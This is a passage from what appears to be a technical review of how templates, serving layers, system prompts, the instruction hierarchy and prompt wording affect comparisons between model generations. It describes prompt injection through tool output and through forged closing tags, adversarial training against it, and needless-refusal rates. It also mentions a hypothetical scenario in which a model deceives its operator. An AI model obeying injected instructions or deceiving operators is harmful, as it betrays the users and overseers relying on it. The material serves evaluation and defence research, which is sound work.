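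In this experiment, models that accepted a system message also received "You are a helpful assistant." with the template, so that sentence may have contributed to their gains. Switching on the template in the current version of lm-eval also removes the space that normally comes before an answer and, if the prompt includes worked examples, splits them into separate conversation turns. IFEval tests how well models follow instructions, which developers train chat models to do with their templates in place, so the gains may be smaller on other kinds of test.

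In *Model benchmarks degraded after re-evaluation*, Etherll complained that a Qwen2.5-7B variant's score on Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models had dropped a lot after a new run with its template, but gave no figures. The leaderboard kept only the latest run, whether or not it had used a template. Anyone comparing the old and new entries would have seen a decline in a model that had not changed. The complaint has too little detail to show why the template lowered the score.

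Leaving out the template can also change what kind of text a model produces. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 open models short openings with no particular topic, such as "Actually,", without a template, and collected 16,000 outputs from each model. The outputs included fiction, law and cooking, and each model family produced some subjects more often than others. More than half the output of the gpt-oss models was about programming or mathematics, while Llama produced the most literature. With a standard template and an opening such as "Let's think step by step.", the models often just asked what the user wanted to think through.

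Without a template, 6.8% of outputs broke down into repeated phrases. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek and 10.3% for Qwen. A test without templates could therefore penalise one model for a fault that its users seldom see.

Kwon and Zou wanted to see what models write when almost nothing constrains them, so removing the template makes sense. They found that the subjects a model family wrote about most were a poor guide to its abilities. The gpt-oss models, for example, rarely wrote about law but did not necessarily do worse on legal tests. A comparison of two assistants as people use them should give each model its native template. Neither this study nor the IFEval experiment measured the harm from giving a model another model's template.

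### Software between the evaluator and the model

An evaluator who intends to use the native template may not get it. As Bolin points out, the server decides how to arrange the parts of a request into a prompt, and another implementation of the Responses API could arrange them differently. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can connect to any server that implements this API. Two servers could accept the same request for the same open model and give the model different text, without either returning an error. A server that uses an outdated or edited copy of the template file would cause the same problem.

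The harness can also add differences. Unless the user specifies an instructions file, Codex supplies instructions written for the selected model, so an evaluator who changes only the model's name also changes the instructions. The evaluator is then comparing two complete products, which may be what a customer needs but cannot isolate the effect of the model.

Services that pass requests to several developers' models can also alter the settings. LiteLLM, which makes software for this purpose, warns that Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any temperature other than the default. OpenRouter, a similar service, ignores the temperature in requests to Claude Opus 4.7. An evaluator who requested temperature zero through OpenRouter would receive ordinary sampled answers and might report them as temperature-zero results.

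The service's behaviour can change over time too. Until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter ignored one of its settings for reasoning effort on Claude 4.6 and newer models, but since then it has passed the setting on. A request for low effort through that setting would therefore have run at the default effort in May and at low effort in July, even on the same model.

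## System prompts and the instruction hierarchy

Two model generations may give the same system prompt different weight, even when both receive it intact. Model developers now train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by source and gives priority to the higher-ranked one when two conflict. Wallace and colleagues proposed it in 2024, ranking system messages first, then user messages, then tool messages. OpenAI later added a level for developers who build on its models. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting order as system, developer, user, tool.

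OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, has five levels of authority. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists them as root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root covers rules that no message can override, and guideline covers defaults that messages can change.

### What counts as a conflict

Guo and colleagues define what a model should do with a simple procedure. Start with all possible responses and work down the hierarchy. At each level, keep only the responses that satisfy that level's instructions, unless none would remain. In that case there is a conflict, and the model ignores the lower level. If B is the set of responses still allowed and C is the set that satisfies level i, then

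B(i) = B(i−1) ∩ C(i) if any response is in both sets, and B(i) = B(i−1) otherwise.

Suppose the system message says "Answer in English" and the user asks for an answer in French of at most three sentences. No response can satisfy both, so the model should answer in English. Taken literally, the procedure also discards the three-sentence limit, because it accepts or ignores each level's instructions as a whole. Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, ask the model to ignore only the conflicting part, which here would mean answering in English in at most three sentences.

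Two instructions at the same level can also conflict. In a prompt for a model that checks answers, Guo and colleagues specify that the later one takes priority. This matters for models without a system role, such as Gemma 3. A system prompt moved into the user's message has only the user's authority, so under this rule any later text in that message could override it. In a model with a system role, the system prompt would take priority over the user's text.

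A model can be good at following instructions in general but poor at following the hierarchy. With reasoning on, Qwen3-14B scored 89.0% on IFEval, which has no conflicting instructions. Zheng and colleagues also tested it on IHEval, a benchmark for the hierarchy, where it scored 90.3% when the system and user messages agreed and 40.7% when they conflicted.

A model must also separate instructions from data, because some text has no authority to instruct it at all. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains an instruction to end every answer with an emoji. A summary with an emoji satisfies both requests, so the procedure above would allow it. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) counts it as a failure, because tool output is information for the user's task, and the model should not follow instructions in it unless a higher level has given it that authority.

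### How developers train it

Reinforcement learning, which makes a model's better-scoring responses more likely, can teach the hierarchy, but it can also teach shortcuts, such as refusing whenever a password appears. Guo and colleagues designed their training data to avoid this. Their tasks are easy, such as including the word "kiwi" or never revealing a PIN, so a failure usually means that the model mishandled the conflict between instructions. A short Python program grades each response, because a language model acting as judge would be easier to fool.

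Each task has a high-priority instruction, a grading program and a gap for a lower-priority message. During training, a second model fills the gap with a message intended to make the model being trained break the instruction. The second model tests the message on that model's current version and revises it based on the grade, within a fixed number of attempts. The model being trained then answers the final prompt several times, and training updates it based on the grades. As the model being trained improves, the second model has to find harder conflicts.

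Other tasks penalise needless refusal. For example, the system message may give a password and state that it is not confidential, while the user asks for it in a way that looks forbidden. A model trained without these tasks averaged 83.1% on tests of needless refusal, compared with 95.0% for the model trained with them, although it scored slightly higher on the hierarchy.

The table shows results for GPT-5-Mini before and after this training.

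| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 16 tests of the hierarchy | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Conflicts between system and user | 84% | 95% |
| Conflicts between developer and user | 83% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |
| Resisting instructions in tool output (OpenAI's internal test) | 44% | 100% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 83% | 83% |
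| Win rate against OpenAI's o1 in chat | 71% | 66% |

The system message gained authority over the user but not over the developer, so a single score for "hierarchy" can hide differences between pairs of levels. The lower win rate in chat suggests slightly worse performance in ordinary use.

Zheng and colleagues trained models to reason about which instruction takes precedence before answering. They used 7,192 examples and had another model rewrite half of the user requests to conflict with the system prompt. Qwen3-14B's score on IHEval's conflicts rose from 47.8% to 66.0%. The newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had less room to improve, and its score rose from 91.0% to 92.5%.

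### Results across releases

McCauley and colleagues tested 32 model configurations five times each on 2,323 scenarios with conflicting instructions. Models followed the system prompt over the user in 84.6% of cases on average, and the user over tool output in 69.6%. They passed 96.6% and 98.3%, respectively, of similar scenarios without a conflict, so the conflicts caused most of the failures. The table gives the results for model lines with more than one release.

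| Release | System over user | User over tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.2% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.3% | 90.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 90.8% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 72.7% | 44.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73.9% | 57.2% |
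| Kimi K2 Thinking | 85.6% | 56.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8% | 65.9% |

Obedience to the system prompt rose with every Claude and GPT release in the table. MiniMax's rate barely changed and Kimi's fell, although K2 Thinking is a dedicated reasoning model and may not be a direct predecessor of K2.5. Reasoning explains part of OpenAI's gain, since GPT-4o answers without it. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 obeyed the system prompt over the user in 94.0% of cases, still 8 points more than GPT-4o.

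IHEval shows a similar rise for Qwen. With reasoning on, the three Qwen3 models that Zheng and colleagues tested scored between 32% and 41% when instructions conflicted, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 71%. The newer model is also larger, which may account for some of the difference.

Models do much worse when a prompt has many levels of authority. Zhang and colleagues labelled the instructions within a single message with up to 12 levels of privilege and required the model to satisfy every instruction that should take precedence. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 42.7% of tasks, and GPT-5.4 on 39.4%. Zhang and colleagues estimate that at least 80% is attainable. Training on a few fixed roles evidently doesn't teach models to rank instructions in general.

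The notation for these levels also affects scores. The default labels are "Privilege 1", "Privilege 2" and so on, and the lowest number takes priority. An alternative uses labels such as "z=82", and the highest number takes priority. On coding tasks, switching to the alternative lowered GPT-5.4's score by 8.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 8.0, but raised Qwen3.5-122B's by 5.9. Qwen's score rose because it wrote working code more often, although it complied slightly less with the style rules that took priority. Across the whole benchmark, only 2 of 45 pairs of models changed order, so the notation affected the gaps between models much more than their rankings.

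### The stronger-treatment argument

The rise in obedience to system prompts creates a problem for tests of context-dependence. The argument has four steps:

1. Many tests state the situation in the system prompt.
2. Developers train newer models to give the system prompt more authority.
3. The same sentence in the system prompt is therefore a stronger treatment for a newer model, in the sense that it has more effect on what the model does.
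4. A larger behavioural separation in the newer model may come from this stronger effect, and need not mean that the model distinguishes situations more finely.

The system prompt is a natural place to describe a deployment. All of McCauley and colleagues' system prompts give the assistant at least a one-line role, and some describe its work for a health, finance or retail company. But a test can also put its cue in a user message, or in a document that the model reads through a tool. The argument could reverse for tool output, because newer models have learned to disregard instructions there, so a cue that resembles an instruction may affect them less than older ones.

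There is good evidence that newer Claude and GPT models give system prompts more authority, but the evidence for other model lines is mixed. This evidence is behavioural, and better reasoning may have contributed to the change as much as training on conflicting instructions, but the argument holds in either case. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 already score about 98% on conflicts between system and user instructions, so later releases can't improve much on this measure. The problem is therefore probably greatest when an evaluator compares an old model with a recent one.

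In McCauley and colleagues' tool scenarios, the same system prompt text had more effect on GPT-5.4 than on the older GPT-4o. Some of the system prompts include a detailed warning about instructions in tool output, and others don't mention the issue. The warning raised GPT-4o's score by 7 points, from 59.5% to 66.3%, and GPT-5.4's, with reasoning off, by 20 points, from 70.0% to 90.3%. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 gained only 6 points because it started at 93.7%. In log-odds, which have no ceiling, the gain was about 0.3 for GPT-4o, 1.4 for GPT-5.4 without reasoning and 2.6 with it.

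Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added a hint to the system prompt telling models that the system prompt takes precedence in a conflict. The hint raised scores on IHEval's conflicts by 2 to 12 points for the three Qwen3 models and by 20 points for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

However, extra text can become less useful as models get better at obeying the system prompt. Guo and colleagues tried several safeguards, including explaining the hierarchy in the system prompt and repeating the high-priority instruction after the conflicting message. Most helped the original GPT-5-Mini, but after training they helped less and some did harm.

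All these additions tell the model what to do, whereas "This is a live deployment" is a statement of fact. It conflicts with no instruction, so the hierarchy doesn't determine how much it should affect behaviour. Putting a statement in a system message doesn't necessarily make it more believable either, since the model in Chen and colleagues' experiment rejected planted errors more often in a system message than in a tool response. The stronger-treatment argument therefore has direct support when the system prompt gives a directive such as "Act as you would with real customers", but is a plausible hypothesis for plain descriptions of the situation.

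Training on the hierarchy affects more than the simple conflicts in the training data. With a safety policy in the system prompt, Guo and colleagues' trained model gave unsafe responses 0.7% of the time, compared with 6.6% for the original model. This difference alone doesn't show that the trained model gives the policy more weight, because the training could have made it safer even without a policy.

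If a newer model changes its behaviour more than an older one when the system prompt says it is in deployment, it depends more on context for an operator who will use that sentence in that position, even if it is only obeying the sentence. But a researcher may want to know whether the model can recognise a test from realistic details, such as the names and files in a simulated company. Obedience to an explicit sentence is poor evidence of that ability.

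Moving the sentence from the system prompt to the user message can help to distinguish the two. Suppose the sentence produces a separation of 10 points in an older model and 30 in a newer one when it is in the system prompt, but 10 and 12 when it is in the user message. Most of the growth then depends on the system prompt's authority. If the separation instead grew by 20 points in both positions, that authority could not explain the growth. Evaluators can also check whether each model registered the stated situation.

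### Response bias and discriminability

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements, gives a more exact meaning to "distinguishing more finely". Suppose a new system prompt makes a model refuse more unsafe requests. The model may have become better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, which is an increase in discriminability. Or it may refuse more requests of every kind, which is a change in response bias. If H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F is the share of safe requests that it refuses, then

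d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ measures discriminability. The response criterion, c, measures bias, and a lower value means the model refuses more readily. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The table gives invented results for one model under three system prompts.

| System prompt | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | d′ | c |
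|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Second | 93% | 42% | 1.68 | −0.64 |
| Third | 93% | 7% | 2.95 | 0 |

A test with only unsafe requests would give the second and third prompts the same score, even though only the third makes the model better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, without changing its overall tendency to refuse. The second prompt just makes the model more willing to refuse.

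Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied this analysis to 13 models in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They kept the requests fixed and varied the system prompt between eight families, which stressed priorities such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Prompt family accounted for 29% of the variation in the criterion that other factors did not explain, and 8% of that in d′. All 13 models were more biased toward refusing under the "refuse" prompts (average criterion 0.302) than under the "answer" prompts (0.553). For a model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the average, switching from "answer" to "refuse" prompts would raise refusals from about 74% to 82% of unsafe requests and from 4% to 7% of safe ones.

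Models also refused more readily when prompts were more explicit. The average criterion fell from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.435 for explicit ones, and to 0.363 for explicit prompts that included instructions for what to do when unsure. The average d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

An evaluator who compares refusals under "This is a test" and "This is a live deployment" is also comparing two system prompts. If the deployment sentence mainly lowers the model's threshold for refusing, the model will refuse more requests, both safe and unsafe. Refusal rates could therefore differ greatly between the two prompts even if the model is no better at recognising dangerous requests under the deployment prompt.

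The formulas can also compare two contexts, with H as the rate of a behaviour in context A and F as its rate in context B. Suppose one model shows the behaviour 10% of the time in A and 1% in B, a separation of 9 points, and another shows it 70% and 30% of the time, a separation of 40 points. d′ is about 1.0 for both, and the second model is just more inclined towards the behaviour in either context.

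Reporting d′ instead of separation doesn't solve the stronger-treatment problem, however. The same listener has a higher d′ for a loud tone than for a faint one. If a sentence about the situation has more effect on a newer model, it acts like a louder tone, and d′ rises along with the separation.

Gupta and Tanwisuth's results are only indirect evidence about context-dependence, because their prompts gave models instructions on how to respond rather than information about their situation. The study also compares prompts rather than generations and applies signal detection only to refusals. Ten open models received 850 requests per prompt, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received 28 to 30 each. The labels are another source of error. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, sorted the responses into six categories, such as refusal and clarification, and a panel of judges settled disagreements.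 A human rater agreed with the final label on only 72 of 105 responses. Most of the mismatches involved "safe help", such as offering a harmless alternative.

### Judges that put the user first

Evaluators often use a language model to grade answers, and this judge may apply the wrong order of priority to system and user instructions. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) had judges compare pairs of responses and turned the results into rankings. They measured agreement with human-verified rankings on a scale from −1 (complete reversal) to 1 (perfect agreement), with 0 as chance. On a set of instructions with frequent conflicts between system and user, 14 of 16 judges scored below zero, including GLM-4.6 (−0.57) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (−0.47). The other two were Gemini-3-Flash (0.16) and GPT-5-mini (0.21).

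In one example, the system prompt required a single sentence in double quotation marks, and the user asked for at least two sentences in single quotation marks. Gemini-3-Flash chose the response that obeyed the system prompt. GPT-5-mini and GLM-4.6 chose the other. GLM-4.6's stated reason was that the user's latest, more specific instruction should usually take priority.

Such a judge can reverse a comparison between model generations. In McCauley and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 followed the system prompt over the user in 98.3% of conflicts, and GPT-4o did so in 85.7%. A judge that always rewarded the opposite choice would give GPT-5.4 a score of 1.7% and GPT-4o 14.3%, so the older model would appear to lead by 12.6 points.

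Part of the solution is to leave the judge less to decide. Wen and colleagues also gave judges a checklist of requirements that already reflected the correct priorities. GLM-4.6's agreement rose from 0.19 to 0.41 and Gemini-3-Flash's from 0.49 to 0.56 on all instructions with system prompts, including those without conflicts. McCauley and colleagues used programs to check what they could and gave their judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, a detailed rubric for the rest. The judge's pass-or-fail decisions matched human labels on all 300 responses they checked.

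## Instructions written for older models

An instruction can affect two model generations differently even when no other message contradicts it, so that the instruction hierarchy plays no part. The models may differ in how much the instruction changes their behaviour and in how literally they read it. Prompt writers usually adjust a prompt on one model until it works, so the final wording suits that model.

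Suppose a developer wants a model to search the web for recent events, but the model follows the plain instruction "Use the search tool for recent events" only half the time. The developer puts the instruction in capitals, repeats it at the end of the prompt, adds a list of steps, and stops revising once the model searches often enough. A newer model that would have followed the plain instruction may search unnecessarily when given the final version. The rates in the table are invented.

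| Model | Wording | Searches when needed | Searches when not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Plain | 50% | 2% |
| Older | Emphatic | 85% | 8% |
| Newer | Plain | 90% | 5% |
| Newer | Emphatic | 99% | 45% |

The newer model's rate of unnecessary searches is 37 points higher than the older model's with the emphatic wording, but 3 points higher with the plain wording. The emphatic wording also hides the newer model's better judgement. With the plain wording, the newer model's discriminability (d′) is 2.93 and the older model's is 2.05. With the emphatic wording, both are about 2.45.

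### Cases from the developers' guides

Anthropic describes this problem in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which respond more to the system prompt than earlier models did. Wording such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." may make them overuse the tool, so Anthropic suggests "Use this tool when..." instead. Instructions without capitals can have the same effect. Anthropic also warns that "If in doubt, use [tool]" causes overuse in Opus 4.6.

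An old instruction can also have too strong an effect because the model's default behaviour has changed. Opus 5 checks its own work without prompting. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* tells developers to delete reminders such as "double-check your answer" because they lead to excessive checking, and reports that removing verification instructions saves tokens without reducing quality. Fable 5.1 uses less formatting than earlier models, so a paragraph that discourages bullet points and headings can suppress structure that the content needs. This can happen even if the newer models are no more responsive to instructions than their predecessors, because they already do more of what the instruction asks for.

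*What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares leaked system prompts for Fable 5 and 5.1. The older prompt recommended one tool call for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research. The newer prompt replaces these numbers with an instruction to make as many calls as a good answer needs. Breunig suspects that the model had followed the numbers too literally, but the prompts alone can't show why Anthropic made the change.

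A model that follows instructions more literally can appear worse than its predecessor even if it has improved. Code review prompts often include "only report high-severity issues". According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5*, Sonnet 5 may follow this instruction more faithfully than earlier models, finding minor bugs but not reporting them. Measured recall, the share of all bugs that the model reports, can then fall even if the model has become better at finding them.

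Suppose a prompt limits a code review to serious bugs, and the program has 20 bugs, 8 of them serious. An older model finds 12 and reports 10, including some minor ones. A newer model finds 16, including all the serious ones, and reports only those 8. Recall falls from 50% to 40%, although the newer model found more bugs and followed the prompt. The test is at fault because it measures recall against all 20 bugs instead of the 8 that the prompt covers. The older model partly hid this flaw by reporting minor bugs too. Anthropic recommends asking for every issue and filtering the list in a separate step.

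OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* similarly advises developers to start from the smallest prompt that works and not to carry over every old instruction. Older prompts often spell out each step because earlier models needed help staying on track, but with GPT-5.5 this detail can make answers mechanical. The guide also recommends keeping words such as "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for rules with no exceptions. *Using GPT-6* adds that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to instructions in files such as AGENTS.md, which holds directions for coding agents. Unclear guidance in such a file may make the model stop work early. An evaluator who reuses an old simulated workplace should therefore check its files as well as the prompt.

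However, no single style of prompt suits every new model. Opus 5 does better without reminders to verify its work, but Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends explicit instructions for self-checking on long tasks. Many old prompts need little change. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 performs well with prompts written for Opus 4.8, and Sonnet 5 with prompts written for Sonnet 4.6.

### Claude Code's shorter system prompt

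In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Thariq Shihipar reports that the company removed over 80% of the system prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, and found no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

The old prompt told the model to write no comments in code by default, and never more than one short line. Anthropic knew this rule was sometimes wrong, but without it older models often wrote incorrect comments. The new prompt tells the model to match the comments and style of the surrounding code. Anthropic also removed repeated instructions, which earlier models had sometimes needed.

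The result suggests that the newer models did not need most of the old text for these tasks, but not that the text had been harming them. Anthropic also moved some of the material out of the system prompt to places where the model can still read it. Guidance on code review and verification went into "skills", files of instructions that the model loads when it needs them, and directions for using tools went into the tools' descriptions.

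Anthropic gives no scores for this change and doesn't indicate how small a loss its evaluations could have detected. Developers' guidance usually describes what a model "may" do without giving the rates before and after a change of wording. Such advice is good evidence that a problem exists, because the developer has tested the model widely, but an evaluator can't use it to correct a score.

*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) reports accuracy on grade-school maths problems under three prompts. The first contained only the question. The second also asked the model to think step by step. The third called the model "a pure mathematical reasoning engine" and imposed rules, including a ban on using outside common sense. The table shows accuracy on 100 problems and the gap in percentage points.

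| Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 88% | 97% | +9 |
| Step by step | 93% | 99% | +6 |
| Strict rules | 97% | 97% | 0 |

An evaluator who chose the strict rules because they worked best on GPT-4o would have found no improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. In one problem, Ben's phone is "two times older" than Suzy's, which is one year old. Under the strict rules, GPT-5 added two years to one and answered three, but with the step-by-step prompt it gave the intended answer of two.

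The evidence is weak. Khan ran each problem once, and GPT-4o solved four more problems with the rules than with the step-by-step prompt. In a larger run of 1,317 problems, GPT-5 scored 94.0% with the rules and 96.4% with the step-by-step prompt. Khan lists this model as "gpt-5-preview-2024-10-01", which is dated ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it is uncertain which model produced these results.

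### What happens when prompts move

Companies that replace the model in a working product face the same problem as evaluators who reuse a prompt. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem at Tursio, whose search product turns ordinary questions into database queries. Tursio used regression tests, which check that existing functions still work. The same prompts passed all of these tests on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview.

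Here the newer models needed more instruction. The old prompt for extracting filters from a question had three short directions and some examples. GPT-4-32k inferred what the prompt didn't specify, but GPT-4.1 often did not. For example, it didn't sort results by date when a question contained "over time". The new prompts included instructions to infer missing columns and a detailed description of the output format, and some grew from a few lines to a page. GPT-4.1 then passed all the tests.

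More literal reading could explain both this and the shortening of Claude Code's prompt, though the two seem to contradict each other. A literal model is more likely to carry out an unnecessary rule and less likely to supply a missing one. Tripathi and colleagues changed the directions, format rules and examples together, so their result doesn't isolate the cause. They also built a set of 110 questions for future migrations. The hardest questions include some that had failed when the model changed, so the set over-represents the newer models' known weaknesses by design.

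An old prompt can also transfer well. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe having to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a customer-service system that answers questions from supplied documents. They gave candidate models the existing prompt and used another language model to grade the answers. They estimated the grader's error rates from answers that people had marked, and included this uncertainty in their results.

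Claude Haiku 4.5 did much better than Claude 3 Haiku even with the old prompt, which had been tuned for the older model. It led by 12.8 percentage points on the company's own questions (90% interval 6.5 to 19.9) and by 8.2 points on HotpotQA, a public question set (3.9 to 12.7). The tuning may still have reduced its lead, but this can't be checked because Casey and colleagues report results with adapted prompts only for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

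None of the five adapted prompts was clearly better for Nova 2 Lite overall. With key instructions in capitals, accuracy was 2.6 points higher on the company's questions (−2.0 to 7.6) and 1.7 points higher on HotpotQA (−1.1 to 4.6). This is weak evidence of a benefit, but it suggests that emphasis that causes problems in one model may be harmless in another. A prompt from an automatic optimiser raised accuracy by 8.0 points on the company's questions and lowered it by 0.5 on HotpotQA. It also raised the share of company questions that the model declined to answer from 2.1% to 7.5%.

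The old prompt affected which models Casey and colleagues kept. They rejected two gpt-oss models that could not reliably produce the required output format. Qwen3-32B had a similar problem until the team added examples of correct output to its prompt. Without those examples, an evaluator could have mistaken a formatting problem for poor question answering.

Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, tested prompt transfer between models more systematically. They used six methods to search for better prompts for eight models, with 559 chess puzzles for the search and another 559 for testing. They then gave the best prompt from each of seven models to the other models. Compared with a simple one-sentence instruction, the transferred prompt raised the recipient's score in 31 of the 49 pairings, lowered it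 in 16 and left it unchanged in 2.

The prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had the largest benefit on its own model but hurt five of the seven others. The prompt for Jev 1.13, a system that chooses from a list of legal moves, helped all seven other models. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, above the 16.3% average from the best search method run on DeepSeek itself. A prompt's success on one model is therefore weak evidence that it will suit another. Most of these models come from different developers, so the figures may overstate how hard it is to move a prompt between successive releases. But *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the best templates fail to transfer even within one model family.

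A prompt can also change individual answers without changing average accuracy much. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), system prompts optimised for one of 11 models lowered the other models' accuracy by an average of 1.4% on 400 reasoning questions. About 10% of those other models' answers differed from the ones they gave with their original prompts.

### The tuning bias of old tests

If authors tune a prompt to maximise the older model's score, they bias the comparison in a predictable direction. Let Y(m,p) be the score of model m with prompt p, and let a and b be the prompts that give the older and newer models their highest scores. Then

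Y(new,a) − Y(old,a) ≤ Y(new,b) − Y(old,a) ≤ Y(new,b) − Y(old,b)

The middle term is the gap when each model has its own best prompt. Using the older model's best prompt for both shrinks this gap or leaves it unchanged, because the newer model scores no higher with that prompt than with its own best. Using the newer model's best prompt for both widens the gap or leaves it unchanged. In He and colleagues' MMLU scores, GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by 21.5 points with each model in its own best format, by 14.2 with both in GPT-3.5's best (JSON), and by 31.2 with both in GPT-4's best (Markdown).

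The inequality applies to the prompts tested, and chance errors in the scores can break it. It also assumes that both models were tuned equally hard. The chess study shows that a neutral starting prompt does not remove the issue. With the one-sentence instruction, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite trailed GPT-5.6 Luna by 5.4 points. When each model used its best prompting method, Gemini led by 2.2 points, because no search method improved Luna's average.

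A test suite can have this bias even if nobody meant to favour a model. Tursio's developers had adjusted their prompts until GPT-4-32k passed every test, so its 100% score partly reflects their work on the prompts. An equally capable newer model would probably have scored lower at first, because nobody had yet adjusted the prompts to prevent its particular mistakes.

The direction of the effect is harder to predict in tests of behaviour. Suppose researchers revise a scenario until an older model deceives its operator in 30% of runs, and a newer model then does so in 10%. The newer model may be more honest, or the scenario may suit the older model's weaknesses. Emphatic wording could instead make the newer model appear more dangerous. If the older model acted only after the researchers added "You MUST achieve your goal", a newer model might respond to that sentence more strongly.

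Tests of context-dependence can have the same bias when researchers adjust the two contexts separately. They might add capitals and repetition to the description of a live deployment until the older model behaves differently there, but leave the description of the test plain. The added emphasis could then make a newer model's behaviour differ more between the two contexts, even if the model would behave the same way given two plain descriptions.

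## XML tags and tool schemas

Old prompts often contain markup, which shows where each part of the prompt begins and ends. XML tags are a common kind, with `<document>` opening a part and `</document>` closing it. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a letter that includes the sentence "Please reply in French". Without markup, a model might take the sentence as an instruction and write the summary in French. Tags around the letter mark the sentence as part of the text to be summarized.

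Anthropic recommends XML tags for its current models, including Fable 5.2, especially when a prompt mixes instructions, context, examples and changing inputs. It advises giving each type of content its own descriptively named tag. Tags can also be nested, such as several `<document>` tags inside one `<documents>` tag. Anthropic reports that tags reduce misinterpretation, but gives no figures.

Markup may also help because it resembles text the model saw in training, such as web pages and program code. However, according to the 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Use XML tags*, the company did not train Claude on any particular "best" tags.

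The tags an author types differ from the special tokens a chat template adds, although both may use angle brackets. A tokenizer treats `<document>` as ordinary text, while the marker that opens a turn in Gemma 4 is a single reserved token. Anyone who can add text to a prompt can type a tag. If a letter inside `<document>` tags contained `</document>` followed by a command, the command would appear to come from outside the letter. Typing `<system>` in a user message should not give the text more authority, because the instruction hierarchy ranks messages by role.

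The 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Use XML tags* mentioned starting Claude's answer with an opening tag. Newer Claude models reject this technique, known as prefill, so an evaluator who extracts answers from between tags now has to ask for the tags and rely on the model to write them.

### JSON and XML answers compared

Most direct comparisons of JSON and XML test the format of the answer, so they are weak evidence about tags in prompts. In *Structure-BiEval*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) described nested data to 15 open models in plain language and asked the models to write it in JSON or XML. All the models except Qwen3-8B did better in JSON. MiniMax-M1-80k scored 21.7% lower in XML, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 10.3% lower. Any answer that a standard parser could not read scored zero, so a missing bracket or tag could lower the score as much as leaving out all the data.

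Zhao and colleagues suggest that models favour JSON because their training data contains so much code, but they did not test this explanation. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and some, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, date from 2024. The effect of markup also varied between models for tables. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 34.2% lower with HTML than with Markdown, while Qwen3-32B scored 3.2% higher.

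JSON also had a small advantage in *BPMN Assistant* (2025), which tested models on creating diagrams of business processes. The average similarity to the correct diagram was 0.72 with JSON and 0.70 with XML, and there were 2 failures with JSON and 11 with XML. The JSON version used a representation designed for the project, while the XML version used the diagrams' standard format, so the two differed in more than syntax.

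In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) tested whether a structured answer makes reasoning worse. Four models attempted 100 hard competition math problems. In the free-form condition, they reasoned step by step in ordinary text. In the JSON and XML conditions, they had to fill in fields for their understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, each step and the final answer. A fourth prompt asked for the same content in prose, to separate the effect of the format from that of the longer instructions. The table shows average accuracy over three runs, except for GPT-4o's XML result, which comes from one run.

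| Model | Free-form | Detailed prose | JSON | XML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not given | 44.0% | 43.0% |
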